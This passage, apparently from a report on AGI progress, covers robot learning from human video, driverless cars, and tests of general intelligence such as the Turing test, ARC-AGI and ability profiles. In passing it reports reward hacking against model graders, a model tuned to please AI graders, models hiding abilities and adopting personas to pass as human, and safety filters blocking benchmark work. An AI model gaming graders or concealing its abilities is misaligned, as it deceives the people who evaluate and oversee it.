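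These results suggest that skills learned on checkable tasks partly carry over to other tasks. A model that has learned to break up a problem and look for errors can do the same when writing an essay or a business plan, but there it lacks a dependable signal that it has gone wrong.

As a substitute, developers can have another model grade the work. DeepSeek did this for general questions, training its reward model on 66,000 pairs of answers that DeepSeek-V3 had compared. But the team used these preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. The problem persists in stronger models. In *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, solves extremely hard problems but often misjudges what the user wants. He adds that it seems very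 good at producing work that an AI grader will rate highly.

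## Does the same method work on data from the physical world?

Pretraining works on data from the physical world, but the resulting robots are much less reliable than language models are with text. Robots do better in unfamiliar homes if their models have first trained on thousands of hours of video of people handling objects, and the models' errors shrink in a regular way as the amount of video grows. But in a September 2026 trial in 30 homes, the better of two versions failed 44% of its attempts at three chores. Robotics is the strongest test of the claim that sensors drive progress towards AGI, because cameras and other sensors record its training data directly.

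### From camera image to movement

A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Figure's *Introducing Helix 02* describes one that controls a humanoid robot, built by the Californian company Figure. Three neural networks share the work, each at a different speed. Suppose someone tells the robot to carry some bowls to the counter:

1. Cameras in the head and palms record images, sensors in the fingertips measure pressure, and sensors in the joints report the position of every limb. The fingertips can detect a force of three grams, enough to feel a paperclip.
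2. The slowest network interprets the images and the instruction. It passes on a list of numbers that represents the next goal, such as picking up the top bowl.
3. A second network combines this list with the latest sensor readings and sets a target position for every joint, from the legs to the individual fingers. It does this 200 times a second.
4. A third network turns the targets into motor commands 1,000 times a second and keeps the robot balanced.
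5. The movement changes what the sensors record, and the cycle repeats.

In Figure's main demonstration, the robot unloaded and reloaded a dishwasher in four minutes, which at this rate takes about 48,000 sets of joint targets. The third network learned to balance in simulation, using more than 1,000 hours of recorded human motion, and replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code. An earlier model, described in Figure's *Helix*, also estimated what percentage of a task it had completed, which the software used to time the start of the next one.

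The best-known early vision-language-action model was RT-2, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2023. It started from a model pretrained on web images and text and wrote each movement as a short string of tokens, much as Gato had. In unfamiliar situations it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which had no such pretraining. But writing movements one token at a time is too slow for fast control, according to *JoyAI-RA 0.5* (2026), a paper from the Chinese retailer JD. Many newer models therefore have a separate part that produces a stretch of movement at once.

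### Why robots had no equivalent of the web

A web page contains the tokens that a language model learns to predict. A video of someone opening a jar shows what happened to the jar, but it doesn't record the joint positions a robot would need to open it.

Researchers therefore collected most of their data by *teleoperation*, in which a person steers a robot through a task while software records the images and movements. *HumanScale* (Ma, Bi and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is slow because every hour of data needs a robot, a trained operator and a prepared scene. Even a low-cost setup called ALOHA costs about $20,000 per station. In one project, DROID, 50 people collected 350 hours of data over 12 months.

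Open X-Embodiment was the main attempt to solve the shortage of robot data by sharing it. It pooled 60 datasets from 22 types of robot, with more than a million recordings of 527 skills, but these came to only 2,000 to 3,000 hours. Ma and colleagues estimated that all public teleoperation data totals about 20,000 hours. Much of that data is repetitive because the robots stood at fixed workstations and followed scripts.

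Variety in the training data matters a great deal. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, trained versions of its model π0.5 with different parts of the data left out. The full version succeeded in 83% of familiar tests, compared with 57% for a version trained without data from robots in many other homes. Some of the ability to handle new things came from web images and text. Without them, the robot still succeeded in 82% of familiar tests, but in unfamiliar ones it followed its instructions 80% of the time instead of 94%.

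### Learning from people's hands

Since about 2025, robotics researchers have turned to *egocentric video*, which is filmed from the wearer's viewpoint by a camera on the head or chest. People can record it while they cook or work, without a robot. One collection, filmed by 14,228 factory workers with cameras in their glasses, contains 100,405 hours of video, about five times as much as all public teleoperation data.

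To turn such video into training data, software has to work out how the hands moved. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Open-HumanWAM*, describe each hand at each moment with eight numbers: three for the position of the wrist, four for its orientation, and one for how far a robot's gripper should be open. They calculate the last number from the distance between thumb and index finger:

g = (d − d_closed) / (d_open − d_closed)

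Here d is the measured distance, and the other two are the distances for a closed and an open hand. If those are 2 and 10 centimetres, a measured distance of 6 centimetres gives g = 0.5, or a half-open gripper. The software limits g to between 0 and 1. It also removes video in which the hands are out of view, stay still for too long or seem to jump because the tracking failed. The team started with about 104,000 hours of video and kept 50,000.

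Three studies measured what happens as the amount of video grows. NVIDIA's *EgoScale* (2026) used up to 20,854 hours and compared five amounts, starting at 1,000 hours. The model's error in predicting human movements fell by about the same amount each time the data doubled, and this *log-linear* pattern fitted the results almost perfectly (R² = 0.9983, where 1 is a perfect fit). Robots also scored higher with more human video on five difficult tasks, such as rolling up a T-shirt. With a further stage of training on matched human and robot recordings, the average success rate was 54% higher than without pretraining.

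*HumanScale* measured the error on robot movements instead. Its researchers pretrained models on 100 to 5,000 hours of egocentric video, then trained each one on the same 1,500 robot demonstrations of 15 tasks. They tested the models on recordings of those tasks and of 25 others. The results roughly followed a simple formula:

L = a − b ln(D)

L is the error, D is the number of hours of video, and a and b are constants fitted to the results. On the 25 new tasks, a 50-fold increase in data reduced the error from 0.0234 to 0.0204, or by about 0.0005 per doubling. Another reduction of the same size would take another 50-fold increase, to 250,000 hours. Scaling laws for language models show similar diminishing returns, although the formula is different.

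The same researchers pretrained other models on equal amounts of teleoperation data. These models stopped improving sooner on the new tasks, which suggests that varied human video can be more useful than robot data that matches the machine exactly. The size of the advantage is unclear because the paper's abstract reports 24% lower error than with robot pretraining, while its results section reports the same figure relative to no pretraining.

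*Open-HumanWAM* extended the range to 50,000 hours and measured whether robots finished their tasks, mostly in simulation. Success in unfamiliar conditions also rose log-linearly, and it rose faster when the added video covered new tasks and places. The paper also tested physical robots on four tasks with changes to the tablecloth and lighting. The model succeeded 2.5% of the time without egocentric pretraining and 67.5% of the time with 50,000 hours of it.

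Those robots had practised the tasks. In a harder test, a related model attempted 20 real tasks with no further training. It succeeded in 20.0% of attempts after pretraining on 14,600 hours of robot data. Adding 45,900 hours of human video to the pretraining raised that to 30.5%, but the robot still failed more than two-thirds of the time.

### What the video has to contain

More video helps only if it is the right kind. *EgoStudy* (Yuan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) kept the robot data fixed and varied the human video, drawing on about 1,850 hours after filtering. Models learned more from clips that showed a complete action, such as picking up a cup and putting it on a shelf, than from uncut recordings. They also did better with detailed captions than with two-word ones. Variety had the largest effect. Models trained on a single collection of human video made errors 2.8 to 5.7 times as large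 as those of models trained on a similar amount from several sources.

Going from 1% to 100% of the human video cut error by about a fifth when predicting where a real robot's wrist would move, but it did not consistently improve predictions of wrist rotation or finger position. Yuan and colleagues suspect this is because human and robot hands differ too much and tracking software makes too many mistakes with fingers. NVIDIA got better results with a five-fingered hand, but it used about 11 times as much human video and added the matched human and robot recordings, so fine finger control may need both.

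The robot data matters too. In Physical Intelligence's *Emergence of Human to Robot Transfer in VLAs* (2025), researchers added human video late in training, after π0.5 had already trained on data from many robots. In one test, the robot data showed only how to put eggs into cartons, while the human video showed how to sort them by colour. Across four such tests, human video roughly doubled the robot's performance.

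The benefit grew as the earlier robot training became more diverse. With little or no robot pretraining, the model represented images of human hands and robot arms very differently, but the representations began to overlap as robot pretraining increased. Every version had trained on the same human video, so the change came from the robot data. This is consistent with *HumanScale*, where the model trained on human video first and later learned to control a particular machine from robot demonstrations, since both orders need some robot data.

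### Helix 2.5 in thirty unfamiliar homes

Figure has collected human video on a much larger scale. Its *Introducing Index* describes a phone app that pays people to film themselves doing chores and other work. By the time of the announcement, the app had 264,000 downloads in 108 countries and was receiving 30 minutes of video every second, or 43,200 hours a day before filtering. One day's video is more than twice the world's public teleoperation data. Software and human reviewers remove poor, fraudulent and repetitive videos. The remaining videos are captioned and make up the dataset, which Figure calls Index.

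On 17 September 2026 Figure published a test of Helix 2.5, a model pretrained only on Index. The company took its robots to 30 homes in the San Francisco Bay Area where it had collected no data. The robots had to put 13 to 15 scattered toys in a basket, fold towels and put them in a basket, and make a bed. Under the rules reported in Infobae's *Crean un robot humanoide que dobla perfecto toallas, hace la cama* (2026), the four corners of a folded towel had to meet within about an inch, and the robot had three minutes per towel and one minute for each toy, pillow and side of the duvet. A partly finished chore earned no credit, and an attempt failed if a person had to step in for safety.

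In the test Figure describes as zero-shot, only the homes, toys, towels and bedding were new to the robots, which had trained on all three chores elsewhere. Each chore had its own version of the model.

For comparison, Figure trained a second set of models with the same design and the same chore data but without Index. A Korean account of the test, *Helix 2.5, 처음 보는 30개 집에서 집안일을 수행한 휴머노이드 모델* (2026), lists the number of successes:

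| Chore | Without Index | With Index |
|---|---|---|
| Folding four towels | 12 of 140 (9%) | 87 of 140 (62%) |
| Tidying toys | 7 of 140 (5%) | 56 of 140 (40%) |
| Making a bed | 16 of 140 (11%) | 94 of 140 (67%) |
| Total | 35 of 420 (8%) | 237 of 420 (56%) |

Figure's text rounds the total without Index up to 9%. Either way, the difference is far too large to be luck, and Index is the likely cause because the two sets of models differed only in pretraining. None of the three chores made up more than 1.90% of Index, according to *Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务”* from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, so the model must have learned much of what it needed from other activities. But these are the company's own figures, and nobody has independently reviewed them, as Gulf News' *Robot walks into 30 stranger homes* points out.

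The all-or-nothing scoring makes the improvement look more sudden than it may have been. If a robot has to pick up 14 toys and each attempt is independent, a 40% chance of finishing implies about a 94% chance of success per toy, and the 5% rate without Index implies about 81%. On that assumption, pretraining cut the failure rate per toy from 19% to 6%, about a threefold improvement, while the success rate for the whole chore rose eightfold. To clear all the toys 99% of the time, Helix 2.5 would have to go from failing with about one toy in 16 to failing with about one in 1,400.

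Figure also trained four models on increasing amounts of Index, up to eight times the smallest amount. It predicted the largest model's error to four decimal places from the smaller runs. This error measures how well the model predicts the robot's next movement, so the result doesn't show how much more video it would take to raise 56% to 99%.

### Predicting what a sensor will record next

A *world model* learns to predict what a sensor will record next. Given the current image from a robot's camera and a planned movement, it might predict the image one second later. As with text, the recording contains the right answer. A robot can use these predictions to compare movements before making any of them. If the model predicts that reaching left will knock a cup onto the floor, the software can choose another movement. MuZero planned its moves in a similar way, though it predicted good moves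 and likely results instead of images.

World models can also learn from videos in which nobody has tracked the hands. *JoyAI-RA 0.5* does this by compressing the change between consecutive frames into a short code, which stands in for the unknown action. Its developers pretrained on more than 53,000 hours of human video, along with robot and simulated data, and found no sign that the gains from human video were levelling off. But they warn that simply mixing human and robot data can make a model worse.

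The clearest measured benefit of a world model for control is that a robot needs less physical practice. In the 2022 DayDreamer experiment, Philipp Wu and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, put a four-legged robot on its back and let it learn by trial and error, with no simulator. The robot built a world model from its own sensor readings and practised mostly on the model's predictions. It learned to roll over, stand up and walk in about an hour. Using a standard method without a world model, it learned to roll over in that time but not to stand or walk.

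It is less clear whether world models help with household tasks. *Open-HumanWAM* and *HumanScale* both used *world-action models*, which predict future video and movements together, but neither study isolated the effect of predicting video. Yuan and colleagues directly compared a world-action model with a vision-language-action model in a simulated kitchen. The world-action model succeeded in 45.4% of 240 trials and the vision-language-action model in 43.8%, a difference of about four trials. The world-action model was also built on a larger network, with 14 billion parameters rather than 4 billion, which may explain even that small lead.

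### Driverless cars

Driverless cars are the longest-running attempt to get dependable behaviour from sensor data. Google started its project in 2009, and its successor, Waymo, opened a fully driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. The sensor system Waymo announced in 2024 has 13 cameras, four lidars, six radars and a set of microphones. Cameras capture signs and traffic lights, lidar measures distances precisely, radar measures speed and works better in fog and rain, and the microphones pick up sirens. Software combines the readings, predicts where each car, cyclist and pedestrian will go, and plans a path. Tesla relies mainly on cameras, which are cheaper, but its software has to estimate distances from images.

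By early 2026, Waymo was providing about 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. In China, Baidu's Apollo Go reported 250,000 driverless rides in one week in October 2025.

The main crash comparison comes from Waymo's own researchers. In 2025, Kristofer Kusano and colleagues compared crashes over 56.7 million miles driven by the company's driverless cars with estimates for human drivers in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. A separate study with the insurer Swiss Re, covering 25.3 million miles, found 92% fewer bodily injury claims than for human drivers. Waymo took part in both studies, but a real safety benefit is likely because crash reports and insurance claims both show large reductions.

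Showing a difference in deaths would take far more than 56.7 million miles of driving. About 1.2 people are killed per 100 million miles driven in the United States, so one would expect only about 0.7 deaths in 56.7 million miles of average driving.

These results also apply only within each service's *operational design domain*, the set of areas, roads and weather conditions in which its cars may drive themselves. Waymo maps each city in detail before opening there, and it didn't offer the public freeway trips until November 2025. Snow has long been an obstacle. The cars can also request advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights sent so many requests that a backlog formed. Some cars blocked streets, and Waymo suspended the service.

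Driverless taxis show that sensor data can produce very reliable behaviour, but this took more than a decade of work on one kind of task. They remain narrow systems, and driving more miles doesn't change that. Household robots are meant to handle a wider range of tasks, but their developers have had far less time and data to work with.

### How far robots are from dependable work

Robots already do useful work where companies can control the surroundings. Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* reports that an earlier robot from Figure placed more than 90,000 metal parts for welding during a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory in South Carolina. It did this in about 1,250 hours, or one part every 50 seconds. BMW added safety barriers around it. Homes are less predictable. The same article reports that 1X is taking orders for a $20,000 home robot called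 NEO and will let owners schedule remote human help with unfamiliar tasks.

In a 2026 review of robot manipulation, Epoch AI found that most demonstrations still use robots tuned to specific tasks in specific settings. It considers this the main obstacle and advises against assuming a skill will carry over unless someone has shown that it does. The robots are also typically 3 to 10 times slower than people, though that matters less if a machine can work 20 hours a day or while its owner is out.

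Sensor data now improves robots fairly predictably, at least as measured by error in predicting movements. The evidence that it predictably widens what robots can do is weaker. *Open-HumanWAM* found a regular rise in task success, but mainly in simulation, and Figure's trial compared only full pretraining with none. Neither shows when, or with how much data, a robot could do housework unsupervised.

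The sensor claim therefore holds in a limited form. The useful data came from cameras on people doing something with a purpose, and researchers had to filter it, track the hands and usually describe the action in words.

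## How would general intelligence be recognised?

Researchers have not agreed on a test for AGI. They have proposed judging a system by its conversation, how efficiently it learns, its scores across a range of mental abilities, and the jobs it can do or discoveries it can make. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) lists more than a dozen proposals. AI systems have already passed two well-known tests, the Turing test and a set of puzzle games called ARC-AGI-3. Neither result settled whether those systems have general intelligence, because a system can pass both tests and still lack abilities that most people have.

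### The Turing test

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed what he called the imitation game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, and both try to convince the interrogator that they are human. The machine passes if the interrogator can't reliably pick out the person. Turing thought this would test intelligence broadly, because an interrogator can bring up almost any subject.

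In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 126 students and 158 people recruited online. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with a person and a program side by side before saying which was the person. The results cover 1,023 rounds.

| Program | Share of games in which the interrogator chose it as the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with persona | 73% |
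| Llama 3.1, with persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, no persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 21% |

The *persona* was a set of extra instructions to write like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. The prompt without it still included the instruction to pass as human, recent news and the rules of the game. The persona doubled GPT-4.5's success rate. Since the model was the same in both conditions, the interrogators were responding in large part to its manner.

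Whether GPT-4.5 needed the persona to pass depends on the pass mark. Jones and Bergen required that interrogators do no better than chance, and GPT-4.5 without the persona failed this test among the students. Turing predicted only that an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. GPT-4.5 met that standard even without the persona, since interrogators were right 64% of the time.

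The main objection to the test is that its result depends on the judges. Interrogators judged ELIZA, a simple program with no understanding of what they typed, to be human in almost a quarter of its games. They made small talk in 61% of all games and asked about knowledge or reasoning in only 12%. They were most accurate when they said something bizarre or tried a known trick for derailing language models, such as telling the program to ignore its instructions. Knowing too much could also reveal that a program was not human, so a model sometimes had to hide its abilities to pass.

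Jones and Bergen regard the Turing test mainly as a measure of whether a program can stand in for a person without anyone noticing. This ability matters for fraud and some jobs, but a five-minute chat with a median of eight messages can't show whether a program could learn a trade.

### Legg and Hutter's formula

In 2007 Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to remove the human judge altogether. They defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and wrote the definition as a formula:

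Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

- Υ (upsilon) is the intelligence score.
- π is the agent, meaning whatever rule it uses to choose its actions.
- μ is an environment, such as a maze or a game, that responds to the agent's actions and gives it rewards. The sum Σ covers every environment that a computer could simulate.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.
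- K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that simulates the environment. Simple environments have short programs.

The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, and each extra bit of program length halves it. Suppose that only two environments exist. A's shortest program has 3 bits and B's has 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. (Real programs would be far longer.)

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Υ |
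|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.9/8 + 0.1/32 = 0.116 |
| Second | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6/8 + 0.9/32 = 0.103 |

The second agent has the higher average reward, 0.75 compared with 0.5, but the first has the higher Υ because it does better in the simpler environment. With only two environments, this favours a specialist. In the full sum, an agent that does well in only a few environments loses the weighted reward it could have earned in all the others.

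Nobody can calculate Υ exactly. The sum has infinitely many terms, and K is *uncomputable*, meaning no program can work it out for every environment. Proving that a program is the shortest requires ruling out all shorter ones. Some of those run for a very long time, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever stop.

K also depends on the programming language. If B took 3 bits in another language and A took 5, the second agent would score 0.131 and the first 0.041. Because of this dependence, Jan Leike and Hutter concluded in 2015 that the measure is entirely subjective.

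Researchers have built approximations of the formula. In 2011 Legg and Joel Veness sampled random programs in a very simple language and used them as environments to rank several basic learning agents. José Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe designed a test that generates interactive environments and adapts to the agent's level and speed. The formula is useful as a definition because it makes breadth part of intelligence and doesn't mention human beings. But it gives no way to tell where human level lies, which a test for AGI needs.

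### Chollet's definition and the ARC puzzles

The AI researcher François Chollet objected to measuring intelligence by skill at all. With unlimited training data, a developer can make a system skilled at almost any task, according to ARC Prize, the foundation he co-founded. AlphaGo Zero, for example, became superhuman at Go by playing millions of games against itself, far more than a person could play in a lifetime.

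In 2019 Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. The definition, which ARC Prize still uses, accounts for what the system knew at the start, how much practice it had, and how much the new task differed from anything it had met before. If two systems with the same initial knowledge reach the same level in an unfamiliar game, one after 20 rounds and the other after 20,000, the first is more intelligent under this definition.

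Chollet published the definition with a set of puzzles now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the second grid in each pair follows from the first by a hidden rule. Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) gives two examples: objects fall as if pulled by gravity, or everything disappears except the largest shape. The system then gets a new grid and has to produce the matching one. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising past answers shouldn't help. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, has the same format with harder rules. People need about 30 seconds for an average puzzle in the first set and about five minutes for one in the second.

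| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | competition winner | about 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | early 2024 | best result | about 34% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | late 2024 | best competition result | 55.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | language models without a reasoning stage | 0% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | late 2025 | competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% |

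Some of these scores come from different hidden sets of puzzles, so small differences between them mean little. The figures up to 2024 come from *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the zero from ARC Prize (2025), the 24% from the foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), and those for Opus 5 from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*.

Between 2020 and early 2024, developers scaled up language models by a factor of more than 10,000, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 score rose only from 20% to 34%. Scores rose quickly once programs adapted to each puzzle as they worked on it. Some adjusted their parameters using the puzzle's own examples, and later models wrote out long chains of reasoning. This suggests that pretraining alone contributed little to the ability these puzzles measure.

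However, high scores don't require a general system. Cognizant trained a small model, with 75 million parameters, only on ARC puzzles. It solved about 76% of a public ARC-AGI-1 set, and training and answering together took little more than four hours on one GPU. An even smaller model of 7 million parameters reached about 45% on ARC-AGI-1, according to *Explore Before You Solve* (2026). Neither model can hold a conversation. A narrow system whose designers know the format can therefore pass, or nearly pass, a test of efficient learning.

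### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the static puzzles with 135 small games. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes this as the first major change of format since 2019. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Without being told the rules or the goal, the player has to work out what each action does and what counts as winning, then apply the lessons of early levels to harder ones. The designers kept out words, numbers and cultural symbols so that the games would depend on basic notions such as objects and gravity.

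The score depends on how many actions the player takes. For each level that an AI completes, the formula is:

S = (h / a)²

Here h is the number of actions in a typical human solution, and a is the number the AI took. If people need 10 actions and the AI takes 20, it scores 25% for the level. A cap limits the credit for beating the human figure, and an unfinished level scores zero. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first has a weight of 1/15 and the last 5/15, so an AI that matches people on the first four and fails the fifth scores 10/15, or 67%. The final score is the average over all games.

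A score of 1% therefore doesn't mean that a model solved one game in 100. Ten people tried each game, and it qualified if at least two of them finished it, so ARC Prize's statement that people can solve 100% of the games doesn't mean that a typical person would score 100%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from the game logs that the average human tester scored 48% on the 25 public games. OpenAI had an interest in showing that the test was hard, but one would expect a figure well below 100% under these rules.

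When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives slightly different figures, which ARC Prize revised in April. In mid-2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%, nearly 20 times the score of the model before it. In *OpenAI GPT-5.6*, the blogger Alberto remarked that models would master the test by the end of the year if the trend continued. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra received two very different scores in September.

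### GPT-6 Astra's two scores

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another on the same 55 games. The harnesses differed in what Astra could remember from one move to the next.

The standard harness works the same way for every company's models. A model reasons privately before it acts, but the harness discards this reasoning after each move and keeps only any notes the model writes in its reply. The second harness, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, uses features that OpenAI built for its own models. It keeps the private reasoning between moves and summarises the history when that gets too long.

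| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Astra did better at its lowest setting with the adapter than at its highest setting without it. OpenAI had found a similar effect in July, when the same two features raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

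The standard harness is better for comparing models from different companies, because every model gets the same conditions. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that headlines comparing Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% mixed the two harnesses. On the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%. The adapter seems fairer for comparing Astra with people, since human players didn't forget their reasoning after every move.

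The adapter would be unfair if it contained hints about the games. Duke University researchers built a harness around known games that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0% on a different one. Chollet objects to such harnesses but accepts general settings available to all of a company's customers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The adapter's features are settings of this general kind.

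With the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. By Chollet's definition this is the most important result, because it compares how much experience Astra and the human players needed. Astra cost about $315 a game, far more than the human testers, whom ARC Prize paid about $13 for each game they tried plus $5 for each one they finished.

ARC Prize nevertheless doesn't claim that Astra is AGI, and it had said at launch that a perfect score would not be proof. The games have fixed rules and a definite end, unlike much of life. Chollet's definition also covers any skill that people can acquire, but ARC-AGI-3 tests only one kind. Before the result, Chollet held that a rapid rise in scores would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*. That is compatible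 with ARC Prize's statement that a perfect score would not be proof.

### A profile of ten abilities

Another approach is to test a system on each main part of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. Its ten abilities come from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists derived from a century of test results by grouping tasks on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability counts for 10% of the total score, and a system that scored 100% would be AGI.

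| Ability | Example | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | science, history, common sense | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | understanding a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | algebra, calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | finding an unstated rule | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | updating a list of digits | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | recalling a story later | 0% | 0% |
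| Long-term memory retrieval | recalling facts without inventing any | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | noticing what is wrong in a picture | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | keeping to a rhythm | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | reaction time, reading speed | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

These scores are old for this field, but newer ones are hard to find. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (November 2026) still relies on them.

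A profile is harder to game than a single test. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that psychologists fixed the ten-part structure before anyone applied it to AI, so a developer can't choose the abilities that suit its system. The total score is less useful because an average can hide a complete failure. A system with full marks in nine abilities and none in long-term memory storage would score 90%, even though it couldn't remember a colleague's name the next day. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system that can't retain new information can count as generally intelligent.

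One solution is to replace the ordinary average of the ten scores with their *geometric mean*, the tenth root of their product, which is zero if any score is zero. By this measure GPT-5 would score 0% instead of 57%. But if its memory storage rose to a tenth of full marks, the geometric mean would jump to 49%, while the ordinary average would rise only to 58%. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) seeks a compromise with a score that penalises imbalance between abilities. Burnell and colleagues' faculty-by-faculty comparison leaves any weakness visible.

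How much a zero on one ability should matter depends partly on how we judge people with a similar deficit. After brain surgery in 1953, an American named Henry Molaison could form almost no lasting new memories. He could still talk, reason and do well on intelligence tests, and few would say he lacked general intelligence. But he needed care for the rest of his life, so an AI with the same deficit could hardly do most jobs unaided.

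The weights also determine how much physical abilities count. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch, movement and other physical abilities. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) proposes a score in which sensing and movement make up half the total. A chatbot with perfect marks for thinking and none for movement would be AGI on the first scale and get 50% on the second.

Human tests can also mislead when the test-taker is a machine. In people, abilities tend to go together, so a short test can indicate many abilities it doesn't measure. For example, an adult who has mastered calculus can almost certainly remember a story overnight. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none in memory storage, so testers can't assume that a machine has the abilities they didn't test.

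### Jobs and discoveries

In 2005 the AI researcher Nils Nilsson proposed the *employment test*, in which a machine has to do the jobs people are paid to do. He would measure progress towards human-level AI by the share of those jobs that machines could do acceptably. This avoids guessing which mental abilities matter, because employers already know what they need.

Nobody has run the test in full, but several benchmarks use samples of paid work. One of the hardest is GDPx, which the research firm SemiAnalysis published in November 2026. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* describes tasks from 11 fields, with a limit of eight hours per task. In the finance tasks, the agent has to find what it needs among thousands of files. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, but every model scored zero in law.

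The scores are low partly because the companies' safety filters blocked some of the work. Astra would have come first if the three most affected fields were excluded. The sample leaves out government, insurance and property. The 14 start-ups that wrote the tasks sell training data to AI companies, so future models may train on similar material.

EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9%* (2026) notes that OpenAI published no result for Astra on GDPval, the company's own test of paid work. OpenAI's charter defines AGI by economically valuable work, so the puzzle scores don't show whether Astra meets that definition.

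For OpenAI and Microsoft, the definition also had financial consequences. Under their original partnership, Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's technology did not extend to AGI, and OpenAI's board would decide when OpenAI had achieved it. The Information reported in 2024 that the two companies had agreed to define AGI as systems capable of earning at least $100 billion in profits. In October 2025 they revised the contract so that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI, and Microsoft would keep rights until 2032 to models developed after AGI. A profit threshold is easy to check, but a company could reach it with a very good narrow product, and might not reach it with a generally intelligent system that it didn't sell.

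Gary Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage agreed on a list of ten tasks, including following the plot of a new film, learning an unfamiliar video game within hours, writing legal briefs without invented cases, and making a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. Success on eight would be strong evidence of generality, according to AGI Society. The variety of the tasks is an advantage, but most people could not do several of them. Another task is to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, which a jury would have to judge.

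Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a harder test. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes it as training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Deriving it would be impressive evidence of original thought, but a failure would show little because almost every physicist of 1911 would have failed too.

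The test would also be difficult to run fairly. A single preface added to a scanned book after 1911 could give away part of the answer. The surviving text from before 1911 is only a small part of what large models now train on, so a system might fail from lack of data. Testers would also know the answer and might steer the system towards it with their questions.

### When a high score misleads

*Contamination* occurs when test questions or their answers get into a model's training data. Suppose a model can solve half of a test's questions, and a fifth of the questions have leaked. If it has memorised the leaked answers, it will score 20% + (80% × 50%) = 60% instead of 50%. Keeping the questions secret prevents this, but a company testing a model on another company's servers has to send the questions there.

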